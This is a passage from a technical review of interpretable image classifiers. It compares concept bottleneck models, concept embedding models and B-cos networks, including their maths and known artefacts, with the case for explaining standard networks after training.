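Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, take concepts from elsewhere. Despite the name, their design is a by-design model, because it replaces the last layers of a trained network with a concept bottleneck. The backbone stays fixed. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, possibly from another dataset, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups' feature vectors. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, $v_i$, represents the concept. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of a new image, its concept score is

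$$\frac{\langle h(x), v_i\rangle}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2},$$

which measures how far the vector extends in that direction. A sparse linear layer, one with most weights at or near zero, then predicts the class.

If no example images are available, the concept vector can come from CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. The vector for "stripes" is CLIP's encoding of that word. This method requires CLIP's own image encoder as the backbone, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

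The design also permits permanent edits. Correcting a concept score changes one prediction, but someone who notices that a class relies on an irrelevant concept can change that concept's weight for the class, which affects every later prediction.

When the concepts are too few to separate the classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear predictor that uses the backbone's features directly. It recovers most of the lost accuracy. They found that it mostly corrected mistakes and left confident predictions alone, though they accept that it could dominate if the concepts were inadequate. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) object that this effectively combines the bottleneck with an ordinary classifier. The objection is sound, because the image then affects the score directly as well as through the concepts, so the concepts explain only part of it.

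Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the choice of concepts as well. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-3, a language model, lists important features of each class, things often seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name and concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images.
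2. CLIP rates how well every remaining concept matches every training image, and the backbone computes its own features for the same images.
3. Training fits a linear layer on the backbone's features so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's ratings for one concept. The procedure drops concepts that the layer can't reproduce well.
4. A sparse final layer learns to predict the class, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

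The method uses CLIP only as a teacher, so it works with any backbone. It produced the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts.

Yang and colleagues use CLIP to score the concepts. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a second language model splits them into short phrases. The researchers remove class names, then use a selection algorithm that favours phrases that fit few classes and together cover varied aspects of appearance. Each concept score is the dot product of CLIP's image and text vectors, so only the final layer needs training. The approach is most useful when labelled data is scarce. With one labelled image per class, it averaged 63% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 52% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP features.

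CLIP has since become the main backbone for concept bottlenecks, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026). But using fewer labels can weaken the original argument for the design. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, note that label-free models do not easily support interventions.

### Richer concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models for tasks where the labelled concepts don't contain enough information to determine the class. One of their tests has 256 classes of face photographs but only six yes-or-no concepts, which allow at most 64 combinations. Adding unlabelled scores to the bottleneck can restore accuracy, but in their experiments it made interventions much less effective.

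Their alternative gives each concept two vectors, both computed from the image. One, $c_i^{+}$, represents the concept as present, and the other, $c_i^{-}$, represents it as absent. The model also estimates the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present, and passes the predictor a mixture:

$$c_i = p_i\, c_i^{+} + (1-p_i)\, c_i^{-}.$$

If the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.1 but a person knows that the wing is black, they can set $p_i$ to 1, which replaces the mixture with $c_i^{+}$. During training, the method randomly replaces some probabilities with true labels so that the predictor learns to respond to such corrections.

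In a concept embedding model, the user sees only the concept probabilities, while the predictor receives vectors. The model can therefore assign different classes to two birds with the same probability for every concept, which could not happen in the original concept bottleneck model. For this reason, Parisini and colleagues argue that concept embedding models favour accuracy over interpretability.

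Hill and colleagues found that the vectors for a broad concept such as "contains vegetables" can also encode finer ones, such as "contains onions", that nobody had labelled. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes each vector using a few features from a large learned set, and treated each feature as a possible sub-concept. They then trained a hierarchical model on both levels, so that marking onions as present also marks vegetables as present. In a study of 20 people, participants agreed that an ImageNet picture showed its automatically named sub-concept 55% of the time, compared with 1% for random pictures. The sub-concepts are far from arbitrary, but many of their names are wrong or unclear.

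Other hierarchies organise the classes. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) predicts a broad class such as "dog" from general concepts and the breed from specific ones. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) uses a decision tree with a few concepts at each fork, partly to stop a model from using vehicle concepts such as "doors" to recognise cats.

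In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the list of concepts with ordinary prose. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, software removes the class names, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. Anyone can read the captions, and a user can intervene by editing them, but the text classifier is itself a large neural network. Cagliyan and colleagues identify the phrases that mattered by using gradients and then measuring how far the logit falls when they delete phrases, so this part of the explanation is post-hoc.

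## The case for B-cos networks

The explanation of a B-cos network's output covers every layer from the pixels to the logit, whereas prototype networks and concept bottleneck models explain only their last steps and leave the backbone hard to follow. Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced the design in 2022 by changing the small calculation that all the layers repeat.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

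Böhle and colleagues argue that an explanation should accurately summarise what the network computed and that people should be able to read it. The Input×Gradient maps of standard piecewise linear networks are nearly accurate summaries, but people cannot read them. Other researchers responded with explanation methods that produce better-looking maps, but Böhle and colleagues object that these maps are often less faithful to what the network computed. They instead keep the linear function that the network computes for each image as the explanation, and change the network to make that function readable.

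The weights of even a simple linear classifier can be hard to interpret if the image contains distractors, such as a background. Suppose one input measures the object plus the brightness of the background, and a second measures only the background. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second input gets as much weight as the first, although it carries no information about the object. These weights suit the task but don't resemble the object. Böhle and colleagues want weights that resemble the object, a property they call weight-input alignment.

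Earlier researchers had increased alignment through the training procedure, for example by adding a term to the loss. Böhle and colleagues instead changed the architecture, using an operation that encourages alignment. They found that *Decoupled Networks*, a 2018 paper about improving accuracy, had already tested an equivalent of one version of this operation.

### The B-cos unit

The weighted sum that a unit in an ordinary layer computes from its inputs $x$ and weights $w$ depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them:

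$$w^\top x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\,\cos(x,w).$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An ordinary unit can produce a large output from badly aligned weights as long as the weights are large. The B-cos unit rescales its weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and raises the size of the cosine to a power $B$ while keeping its sign:

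$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B}\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\cos(x,\hat w)\big).$$

Since $\hat w^\top x = \lVert x\rVert\cos(x,\hat w)$, one cosine factor combines with $\lVert x\rVert$ and the sign to give an ordinary weighted sum, and $B-1$ factors remain:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \hat w^\top x\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

For $B$ above 1, the unit therefore computes a weighted sum and shrinks it more the worse the alignment.

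For the input $x=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and the weights $\hat w=(1,0)$, the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is $3/5=0.6$. With $B=1$, the output is the weighted sum, 3. With $B=2$, the output is $3\times0.6=1.8$. Multiplying the inputs by the effective weights $0.6\times(1,0)=(0.6,0)$ gives the same result, so the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. If the weights instead point the same way as the input, $\hat w=(0.6,0.8)$, the output is 5 for every $B$, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. This is the maximum, because a B-cos unit cannot output more than the length of its input.

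An input with a contribution of 0 can still affect the output. If the second input in the first example drops from 4 to 0, the input vector lines up with $(1,0)$, and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The second input had been lowering the output by reducing the cosine, which is held fixed in the effective weights. The contributions add up exactly to the output for this input vector, but they can't be used to predict what would happen if the vector changed.

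### One matrix for each image

A layer contains many units side by side, and their effective weights form the rows of a matrix. Write $a_j$ for the input to layer $j$ and $\hat W_j$ for its weights, with each row scaled to length 1. The layer computes

$$\widetilde W_j(a_j)\,a_j, \qquad \widetilde W_j(a_j) = |\cos(a_j,\hat W_j)|^{B-1}\odot \hat W_j,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each row by its own factor. The matrix changes with the input, so the layer is not linear overall, but for any given input it acts as a single matrix. Böhle and colleagues call this property dynamic linearity.

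A sequence of matrices can be multiplied into a single matrix. Suppose $x=(3,4)$ and $B=2$, and the first layer has two units with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their outputs are $3\times0.6=1.8$ and $4\times0.8=3.2$, so for this input the layer's matrix has 0.6 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A second layer has one unit with weights $(0.6,0.8)$. The cosine between these weights and the unit's input $(1.8,3.2)$ is about 0.991, and the unit outputs about 3.61. Scaling those weights by the cosine gives effective weights of $(0.595,0.793)$, and multiplying these by the first layer's matrix gives $(0.357,0.635)$. Applied to the original input, these combined weights give contributions of 1.07 and 2.54, which add up to the same 3.61.

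For a network of $L$ layers, the product is

$$f(x)=W(x)\,x, \qquad W(x)=\widetilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\widetilde W_2(a_2)\,\widetilde W_1(x).$$

In an ImageNet classifier, $W(x)$ has a row for each of the 1,000 classes and a column for every number in the image. Multiplying the row for class $c$ by the image, entry by entry, gives the contributions to that class's logit:

$$s_c(x) = [W(x)]_c^\top \odot x.$$

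Adding the entries for each pixel gives the contribution map, which is a B-cos network's built-in explanation. The map is an exact summary because the contributions of all the pixels add up to the logit. Software can compute the map with one backward pass, much like a gradient, but with the cosine factors held fixed.

The same calculation can stop at any layer and explain a feature inside the network. In a B-cos version of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, Böhle and colleagues found features in layer 87 that respond to bicycle wheels, red bird beaks or faces with headgear, in varying colours, sizes and poses. Users can also subtract one class's contribution map from another's. If two classes have nearly equal logits, the difference shows which parts of the image favour each.

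### Reading colours from the matrix

A row of $W(x)$ can also serve as a colour picture of what the network responded to. This depends on giving B-cos networks six values per pixel, $[r,\,g,\,b,\,1-r,\,1-g,\,1-b]$, instead of the usual three, with $r$, $g$ and $b$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The extra numbers solve two problems. The first is that a black pixel is normally $(0,0,0)$, and since a contribution is a weight times an input, black pixels could never contribute anything. Training would then favour bright parts of the image. With six channels, the numbers for every pixel sum to 3, so dark and bright pixels have the same total input. The second problem is that alignment depends only on a vector's direction. Under the usual encoding, the almost black pixel $(0.001,0,0)$ points the same way as pure red, $(1,0,0)$. Their six-number versions point in different directions, so the direction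 alone identifies the colour.

To draw the picture, the software keeps only pixels with a positive contribution and rescales each pair of weights to sum to 1. If the weights for $r$ and $1-r$ are 0.6 and 0.2, the red value becomes 0.75. Pixels with small weights appear nearly transparent. The colours come from the weights rather than the photograph, so a picture that resembles the object is a sign of alignment. The picture leaves out evidence against the class, which appears only in the contribution map.

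### Why training aligns the weights

Each unit in a B-cos network has a limited output, so the whole network also has a maximum output for a given image. It reaches that maximum only if the weights of every unit in every layer align with the unit's input. Training that raises outputs should therefore align the weights with their inputs. Enlarging the weights can't raise the outputs, because each unit rescales its weights to length 1.

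To create that push, Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. A sigmoid turns each logit into its own probability, so the probabilities need not sum to one. The loss falls as the correct class's logit rises and the other logits fall. The same weights have to work for all the training images, so they align with patterns typical of a class rather than any single photograph.

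A network could also lower this loss by collecting evidence against the wrong classes. Böhle and colleagues discourage this by adding a fixed constant, $\log(1/(C-1))$ for $C$ classes, to each logit before the sigmoid. With 1,000 classes, a logit of zero then gives a probability of 0.001. A wrong class's logit can therefore stay near zero and add almost nothing to the loss, but the correct class needs a large positive logit.

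The power $B$ sets how strong the pressure is. In a small demonstration, Böhle and colleagues trained single units to separate one cluster of points from others, in two versions of the task with the other points placed differently. With $B=1$, the best weights for the cluster depended heavily on where the other points were, but with a large $B$ they pointed towards the cluster itself in both versions. The 2022 paper describes this as a change from a discriminative explanation to one based on similarity. This makes B-cos units similar to prototypes, except that a weight vector doesn't have to match any real image patch.

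In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the pictures for "horse" and "car" also look more and more like the objects as $B$ rises from 1 to 2.5, while accuracy falls by about a percentage point. Large values of $B$ also make the signal fade from layer to layer, at times to zero, which stopped the CIFAR-10 networks from training properly. Böhle and colleagues compensated by multiplying each layer's output by a constant, about 89 for $B=2$, which leaves the layers dynamic linear.

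The argument gives a reason to expect alignment but doesn't guarantee how much. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which extends the design to image generation, states that for very large $B$, the cosine must be close to 1 if the output is not negligible. At $B=2$ the requirement is much looser. The unit in the first example has a cosine of only 0.6 and still outputs 1.8 out of a possible 5. *B-cos LM* (2025) measured alignment directly in language models converted to B-cos form. Larger values of $B$ generally increased alignment, but at $B=2.5$ some pairs of weights and inputs were very poorly aligned, even though the best pairs were better aligned than in any other model.

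### Keeping the summary complete

The summary is exact only if the layers have no bias terms. With biases, a network computes $f(x)=W(x)x+b(x)$, and the contribution map leaves out $b(x)$. The map totals can then be highest for a class the network does not predict. Suppose the pixels contribute 5 to "cat" and 6 to "dog", and the biases add 3 to "cat" and 1 to "dog". The network predicts "cat" by 8 to 7, but the contribution maps show "dog" ahead by 6 to 5.

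Böhle and colleagues left biases in some small B-cos networks to test how much they matter. In several of these networks, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the top two logits, so they removed every bias from their convolutional networks. B-cos units are already non-linear when $B$ is above 1, so they need no separate activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Some versions still use MaxOut, which computes two B-cos units and passes on the larger output. For any given image, this selects one of two linear maps, so the summary remains exact.

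Normalisation layers were harder to fit in. They stabilise training by subtracting a mean from the features, dividing by a measure of their spread, then rescaling and shifting the result. The 2022 design left them out, while the 2023 version treats the division as part of the input-dependent matrix and drops the learned shift. Subtracting a mean computed from the current image is harmless because it is a linear operation on the input. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in a ResNet, instead subtracts averages stored during training. These averages act as biases, so Böhle and colleagues removed that subtraction too.

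Attention, the operation that mixes information between patches in a vision transformer, already fits the scheme. It computes mixing weights from the patches and uses them to form weighted sums of the patches, so for a given image it acts as a matrix. This makes it easy to summarise but doesn't produce alignment. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) set three requirements for every layer: its output must have an upper limit, only aligned weights may reach that limit, and increasing its output must increase the final output. Ordinary attention fails all three, because its weights can grow without limit and normalisation erases the size of its input. They therefore used B-cos units for two of its steps and applied normalisation only when computing the mixing weights.

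In the later journal paper, Böhle and colleagues got the best results by replacing only the final step of each attention layer with a B-cos transform and leaving the other steps as ordinary linear maps. The transformers therefore follow the alignment argument less closely than the convolutional networks do.

For transformers, the B-cos summary is also incomplete. A transformer does not inherently encode where each patch is, so most designs add a positional embedding, a vector that marks the location, to the patch's features. Part of the logit then comes from these embeddings rather than the image, so the pixel contributions no longer add up to the full logit. Böhle and colleagues report that the explanations remain just as readable and leave closing the gap to future work.

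*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* had already tried a way to avoid this problem. Each attention layer learns a table of how much any position should attend to any other, and combines it with the mixing weights computed from the image. Nothing is added to the patches, so the pixels account for the whole logit. Multiplying the two tables gave clearly better accuracy than adding embeddings. Position still influences the prediction by changing $W(x)$, but it has no separate contribution to display.

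### Edges and grids in the maps

Some networks still learned biases after their bias parameters were removed. In a B-cos ResNet-18, the contribution maps highlighted the edges of the image, whatever the photograph showed. Böhle and colleagues found that the edges contributed a large positive amount to every class. Because every image has edges, this contribution acted like a constant. The network then seemed to use the object mainly to lower the logits of the wrong classes.

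They checked this by subtracting the average logit over all classes from each logit, which cancels any constant shared by every class. The corrected maps did highlight the objects. The likely cause was the loss, which rewards strongly negative logits for every class but one and so encourages the network to use object features as negative evidence.

Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets instead of publishing the corrected maps. They set the target probability for each wrong class to $1/C$ rather than 0. With the constant already added to the logits, a wrong class meets this target exactly when its logit is zero, so training no longer rewards strongly negative evidence. After this change, the maps focused on the objects. The original maps had correctly shown an unwanted strategy that the network was using, which a tidier explanation method might have hidden. The need to change the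 targets also shows that the architecture alone does not make a B-cos explanation readable.

Other artefacts come from the way a network shrinks its feature maps. B-cos ResNets often produce contribution maps with a grid pattern, which is a particular problem in medical images. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) traced the pattern to layers that keep only every second value in each direction. This sampling turns fine detail into false coarse patterns, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. The pattern enters the features themselves, so a contribution map that summarises the network's computation exactly has to reproduce it.

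Filtering out the finest detail before each reduction removed the grid. Like the fix for the image edges, this changed the network itself, not just its maps. In a pneumonia task, the overlap between a ResNet-50's maps and radiologists' boxes rose from about 5% to about 10%. In a larger network, it rose only from 1.4% to about 2%.

### From regions to concepts

A contribution map covers one image and one class. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* acknowledges that such maps don't show which features a model relies on across a whole dataset, and warns that convincing examples could create "a false sense of security". The maps also locate the evidence without identifying it. If a network labels a basketball photograph "volleyball", the maps for both classes may highlight the same players.

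*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inserting a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Hill and colleagues used to find sub-concepts, into a trained B-cos network. At every location in a feature map, the autoencoder uses at most 8, 16 or 32 entries from a learned dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. Each entry serves as a concept, initially unnamed. The later layers receive only the features rebuilt from these concepts, so the image affects the prediction only through them.

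The autoencoder's first step has no biases, which keeps it dynamic linear. In FaCT, the contributions of the concepts therefore add up exactly to the logit, and the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to each concept's activation. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit, and a contribution map shows which pixels activated that concept. A prototype network or concept bottleneck model can also break the logit down exactly by concept, but its ordinary backbone prevents an exact breakdown of each concept's activation by pixel.

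In the basketball example, four concepts raise the logits for both basketball and volleyball, including ones that respond to balls, jerseys and limbs. One other concept is specific to volleyball and another to basketball. The explanation shows that the two classes share most of their evidence, which the plain maps could not show.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested whether the contributions identify the concepts that matter. They deleted concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the logit and the accuracy fell. Ordering by FaCT's contributions produced a steeper fall than ordering by the approximate importance measures from earlier work. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small number of concepts contributed to every prediction. FaCT's ordering still did better when the researchers left those concepts in place. This is stronger evidence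 than the exact sums alone, since the single-unit example shows that contributions can add up exactly and still fail to predict the effect of a change.

FaCT loses less than three percentage points of ImageNet accuracy compared with the B-cos networks it starts from. Its main weakness is that its concepts can be hard to name. Software that matched them to common English words labelled one "balls" and another "jerseys", but it labelled the limbs concept "flexible". FaCT still measures its concepts exactly, whereas a concept bottleneck model starts with named concepts and may not measure what the names describe.

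Other papers also build on the B-cos unit. *COMIX* (2025) combines B-cos networks with prototypes. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts pretrained models, including CLIP, into B-cos networks instead of training new ones. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applies the unit to graph neural networks, which process linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. These networks attribute a prediction exactly to each feature of each item, provided that they combine information from an item's neighbours by adding it up. The design does not cover networks that take the maximum instead, which is a common alternative.

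### Alignment in standard networks

The case for B-cos networks assumes that standard networks lack readable weights, but Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) dispute this in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*. They start from the same input-dependent matrix, which almost any modern network has, ignoring biases. The matrix is noisy in a ReLU network, and they attribute the noise to the units switching abruptly. A ReLU passes on positive values and blocks the rest, so a slight change to the image can remove a whole piece of the explanation.

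Their method softens the switches only when it computes the explanation, so the network's predictions don't change. A nearly active unit then counts in part towards the explanation. Repeatedly adjusting a photograph that contains no ostrich in the direction the softened matrix gives for "ostrich" makes necks, beaks and eyes appear. Adjusting it along the ordinary gradient mostly adds noise. Across three standard networks, replacing gradients with the new directions improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons on tests of faithfulness, stability and localisation, and worsened them in seven. *DAVE* (2026) takes a related approach for standard vision transformers and can also explain B-cos networks.

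Satkiewicz and colleagues conclude that standard pretrained networks already contain meaningful alignment, with no need for a new architecture or retraining. The ostrich pictures are good evidence that the weights of ordinary networks hold more recognisable structure than raw gradients suggest. But none of the 60 comparisons involved a B-cos network. In ReLU networks, softening the switches also makes the explanation readable but inexact, because the softened matrix multiplied by the image no longer gives the logit. Böhle and colleagues changed the network to keep that exactness.

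## The case for explaining standard models after training

People explain their decisions without knowing how their brains produced them, and others often find the explanations useful. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used this example to distinguish two things people want from an interpretable model. Transparency is an understanding of how the model works. Post-hoc explanation is any other information users can get from the model, and Lipton argued that humans are interpretable only in this second sense. Post-hoc explanation also does not reduce accuracy, because it applies to a finished model. Lipton also doubted that simple designs are automatically transparent, since a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

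Supporters of by-design models justify faithfulness by pointing to the architecture, but supporters of post-hoc methods have no control over the model, as Madsen and colleagues note, so they have to show faithfulness afterwards. Lipton wanted every post-hoc method to state an objective and give evidence of meeting it. Otherwise, he warned, researchers might optimise for plausible but misleading explanations, like those for college admissions decisions that cite "leadership" but disguise discrimination.

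Recent defenders accept that post-hoc explanations are approximate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) answers Rudin by noting that doctors rely on expert colleagues whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. *Position: In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares post-hoc explanations to the simplified models scientists use, which are useful within stated limits. It defends only methods that demonstrably do better than random attribution.

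Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with human experts. A manager might reject an upgrade and blame the budget, but really be worried about how it would affect the manager's own job. More money would not change the decision, so the explanation would not help anyone who wants to change it. A post-hoc explanation can have the same fault, and only a test will reveal it.

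### Explaining the model in use

A by-design substitute explains its own predictions, not those of the model it replaces. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) criticises prototype networks and concept bottleneck models for this, since they require retraining and so can't be used to analyse an existing network. Madsen and colleagues add that companies, including insurers and lenders, mostly use post-hoc explanations because they lack the expertise to develop their own by-design models. They are left to choose between basic interpretable models that aren't competitive, such as decision trees, and off-the-shelf neural networks. Most research also pursues predictive performance alone, so by-design researchers are always catching up.

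Rudin herself co-authored a paper that accepts part of this argument, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). She and her co-authors prefer by-design models where feasible, but they write that many modern models, including large language models, have no known by-design version, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding them.

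Supporters of by-design models reply that companies choose which model to use. In Madsen and colleagues' account of this view, companies that don't validate their models risk serious consequences, and laws requiring explanations may eventually force them to switch. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes built-in explanations as better but laborious to engineer, and asks whether the effort of configuring post-hoc tools would be better spent building explainable models.

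The argument for building an interpretable model instead of explaining a standard one is fairly strong for image classification, where interpretable-by-design models already work on ImageNet and developers can build them from pretrained backbones. But a new model can't explain decisions the old one has already made.

### Asking one model many questions

A by-design model produces explanations in the format its designers chose, such as image patches or scores for listed concepts. Researchers can study a standard model in several ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two broad approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into components and try to work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with concepts the network might use and look for components that match.

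Lipton's list of post-hoc explanations includes written explanations, visualisations, attribution maps and similar examples. Software finds similar examples by comparing the network's internal features for one image with those for other images and reporting the closest matches. A doctor could then see which earlier tumours the network represents most similarly to the new one. This resembles a prototype explanation, but ProtoPNet's designers point out that a standard network doesn't use these comparisons to decide.

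The choice of tools matters most when nobody knows what to look for. Madsen and colleagues describe a hospital that needed staff to enter patient data into a computer, but its automated hiring system accepted only candidates with programming experience. Few people would have thought to include that bias in a list of concepts to check.

Stevens and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, similar to FaCT's, to look for features in CLIP that nobody had listed in advance. Theirs has 24,576 features, one of which responds to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. An explanation from an ordinary concept bottleneck model could include such a feature only if "Brazil" was already on the model's list of concepts. FaCT is an exception among by-design models because it learns its concepts.

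Swamy, Frej and Käser see the variety of explanation methods as a problem in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023), which became a journal viewpoint in 2025. They cite comparisons covering more than 50 methods, which found strong, systematic disagreement between them. There is often no correct explanation to check against, and experts mostly prefer explanations that match what they already believed.

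Swamy and colleagues want explanations to be fast, accurate, actionable, consistent and understandable to non-experts. They object that post-hoc methods often take tens of minutes, rarely indicate how certain an explanation is, and can give very different results with different random seeds. They accept that people will keep preferring large pretrained networks to traditional interpretable models, so they propose making neural networks themselves interpretable. In one of their designs, InterpretCC, a gate selects a few groups of input features for each case and passes only those to small specialist networks. The user can see which features the networks received, but not why the gate selected them.

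Some of these objections don't apply to common methods for images. Swamy and colleagues use "post-hoc" for methods such as LIME and put Grad-CAM in a separate "in-hoc" category because it reads the network's gradients. Grad-CAM is fast and doesn't use random sampling. Swamy and colleagues also take their examples mostly from tables and time series.

Disagreement between explanation methods does affect image classifiers. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who mentioned attribution methods 24 times and named 16 techniques. About half of the respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research.

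Disagreement between explanation tools is harmless if they are used for different questions, as a heat map and a sparse autoencoder are. It is harder to defend between two heat maps that are both meant to show which pixels mattered, unless each comes with the exact statement of purpose that Lipton asked for. Researchers can also use post-hoc tools on by-design models, for example by running Grad-CAM on a B-cos network.

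### Testing explanations by intervention

Some post-hoc methods involve changing a network's internal features and observing what happens. Stevens and colleagues treat an explanation as a hypothesis and use such interventions to test it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post-hoc explanations come from a separate mechanism "with no formal connection to the original model", which reasonably describes LIME but not these intervention methods.

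Their method starts with the vector $x$ that a vision transformer computes for one patch of an image. The autoencoder turns $x$ into a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat x = Wf + b$. The rebuilt vector is slightly wrong, so the method stores the error $e = x - \hat x$. The researchers then change one feature, which gives a new list $f'$, rebuild the vector again and add back the stored error:

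$$x' = Wf' + b + e = x + W(f'-f).$$

Reducing a feature by 4 changes the patch's vector by −4 times that feature's column in $W$. If no features are changed, $x'$ equals $x$ and the network gives its original answer. The test therefore applies to the original network rather than to the autoencoder's imperfect copy of its features.

In one example, a classifier built on CLIP labelled a photograph "blue jay", and the autoencoder found a feature on the wing that seemed to represent blue feathers. When the researchers reduced this feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another example, they suppressed a "sand" feature in a network that labels every patch of a scene. The labels on the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels on the other patches barely changed.

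These results are better evidence than a convincing heat map, because the predictions could have stayed the same. But they are only a few illustrative examples, and Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that finding features to manipulate still takes manual exploration. In the sand example, only the last transformer layer and a linear output layer come after the change. The test shows how those layers use the feature but not how the earlier layers compute it, which most prototype networks also leave unexplained.

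*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that an intervention also doesn't establish what a feature represents. Altering a feature that responded to both blue feathers and blue sky could have produced the same change from blue jay to nutcracker. The paper proposes turning the altered features back into an image so people can see what the intervention changed.

The record of post-hoc methods gives further reason for caution. Madsen and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers propose methods and others later debunk them. They argue that without guarantees, nobody can know when researchers have found a faithful method. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention faithfulness tests that randomise the model's weights, alter the input or retrain the model, and a method can pass one and fail another. In their survey, 23.5% of respondents either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed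 it. Passing relevant tests is a reason to trust an explanation, but many people use explanations without testing them.

### What by-design models leave unexplained

Madsen and colleagues give neural module networks as an example of a by-design model that explains only part of its computation. These models answer a question by chaining small networks with names such as "find" and "filter". People can read the chain, but each small network is a black box, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

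Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models still need post-hoc explanations if they use an ordinary backbone. For example, a birdwatcher who wants to know why the encoder gave "black wing" a score of 0.6 needs a heat map or another post-hoc tool. Caption bottleneck models already include such a tool. Supporters of by-design models can't reject post-hoc tools in principle if their own models need them.

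This argument mostly doesn't apply to B-cos networks, because their summary covers the computation from the pixels to the class score. Supporters of concept bottlenecks can reply that their design at least leaves the user a smaller question, since the user can check a doubtful concept score against the photograph. But the encoder is about as deep as a standard classifier, so explaining its score for "black wing" may be as hard as explaining a standard model's score for "scarlet tanager". The argument also doesn't show that post-hoc tools are faithful.

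Madsen and colleagues conclude that neither approach has been fruitful, and they describe ways to combine them. One is to train an ordinary model so that the faithfulness of its explanations is easier to measure. Deletion tests are unreliable on most models because inputs with missing parts are unlike the training data, and this alone may change the score. Including such inputs in training makes the test more meaningful, and software can then search for the explanation that does best on it. Researchers have tried this on language models without restricting their architecture.

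### Comparing models with the same tools

Research on explanations focuses on developing new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% included a user study. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that existing tools are mature enough for researchers to shift their attention to how interpretable models are and whether newer ones are more interpretable.

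Colin and colleagues propose two lines of work. The first is to compare what different models represent and compute, which researchers can already do with existing tools. The second, which is harder, is to find out whether the people who rely on a model can understand it. Colin and colleagues want independent evaluators to judge this, rather than experts confirming what they already expect, and they write that such understanding "can only be measured, not inferred".

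Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 by applying the same type of autoencoder to both. They found a CLIP feature that responds to crashes in both photographs and cartoons, while the closest DINOv2 feature didn't respond reliably to all the examples. They suggest that CLIP learned more abstract categories from captions, although their evidence comes from inspecting selected features by hand.

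If a by-design model's architecture can't show that people understand it, researchers would have to test whether people understand it better than a standard model. If people understood a ProtoPNet no better than a ResNet, there would be no reason to call it more interpretable. The comparison would also have to include the built-in explanations, because an autoencoder applied only to ProtoPNet's backbone would miss the prototypes, which are the reason for choosing that design.

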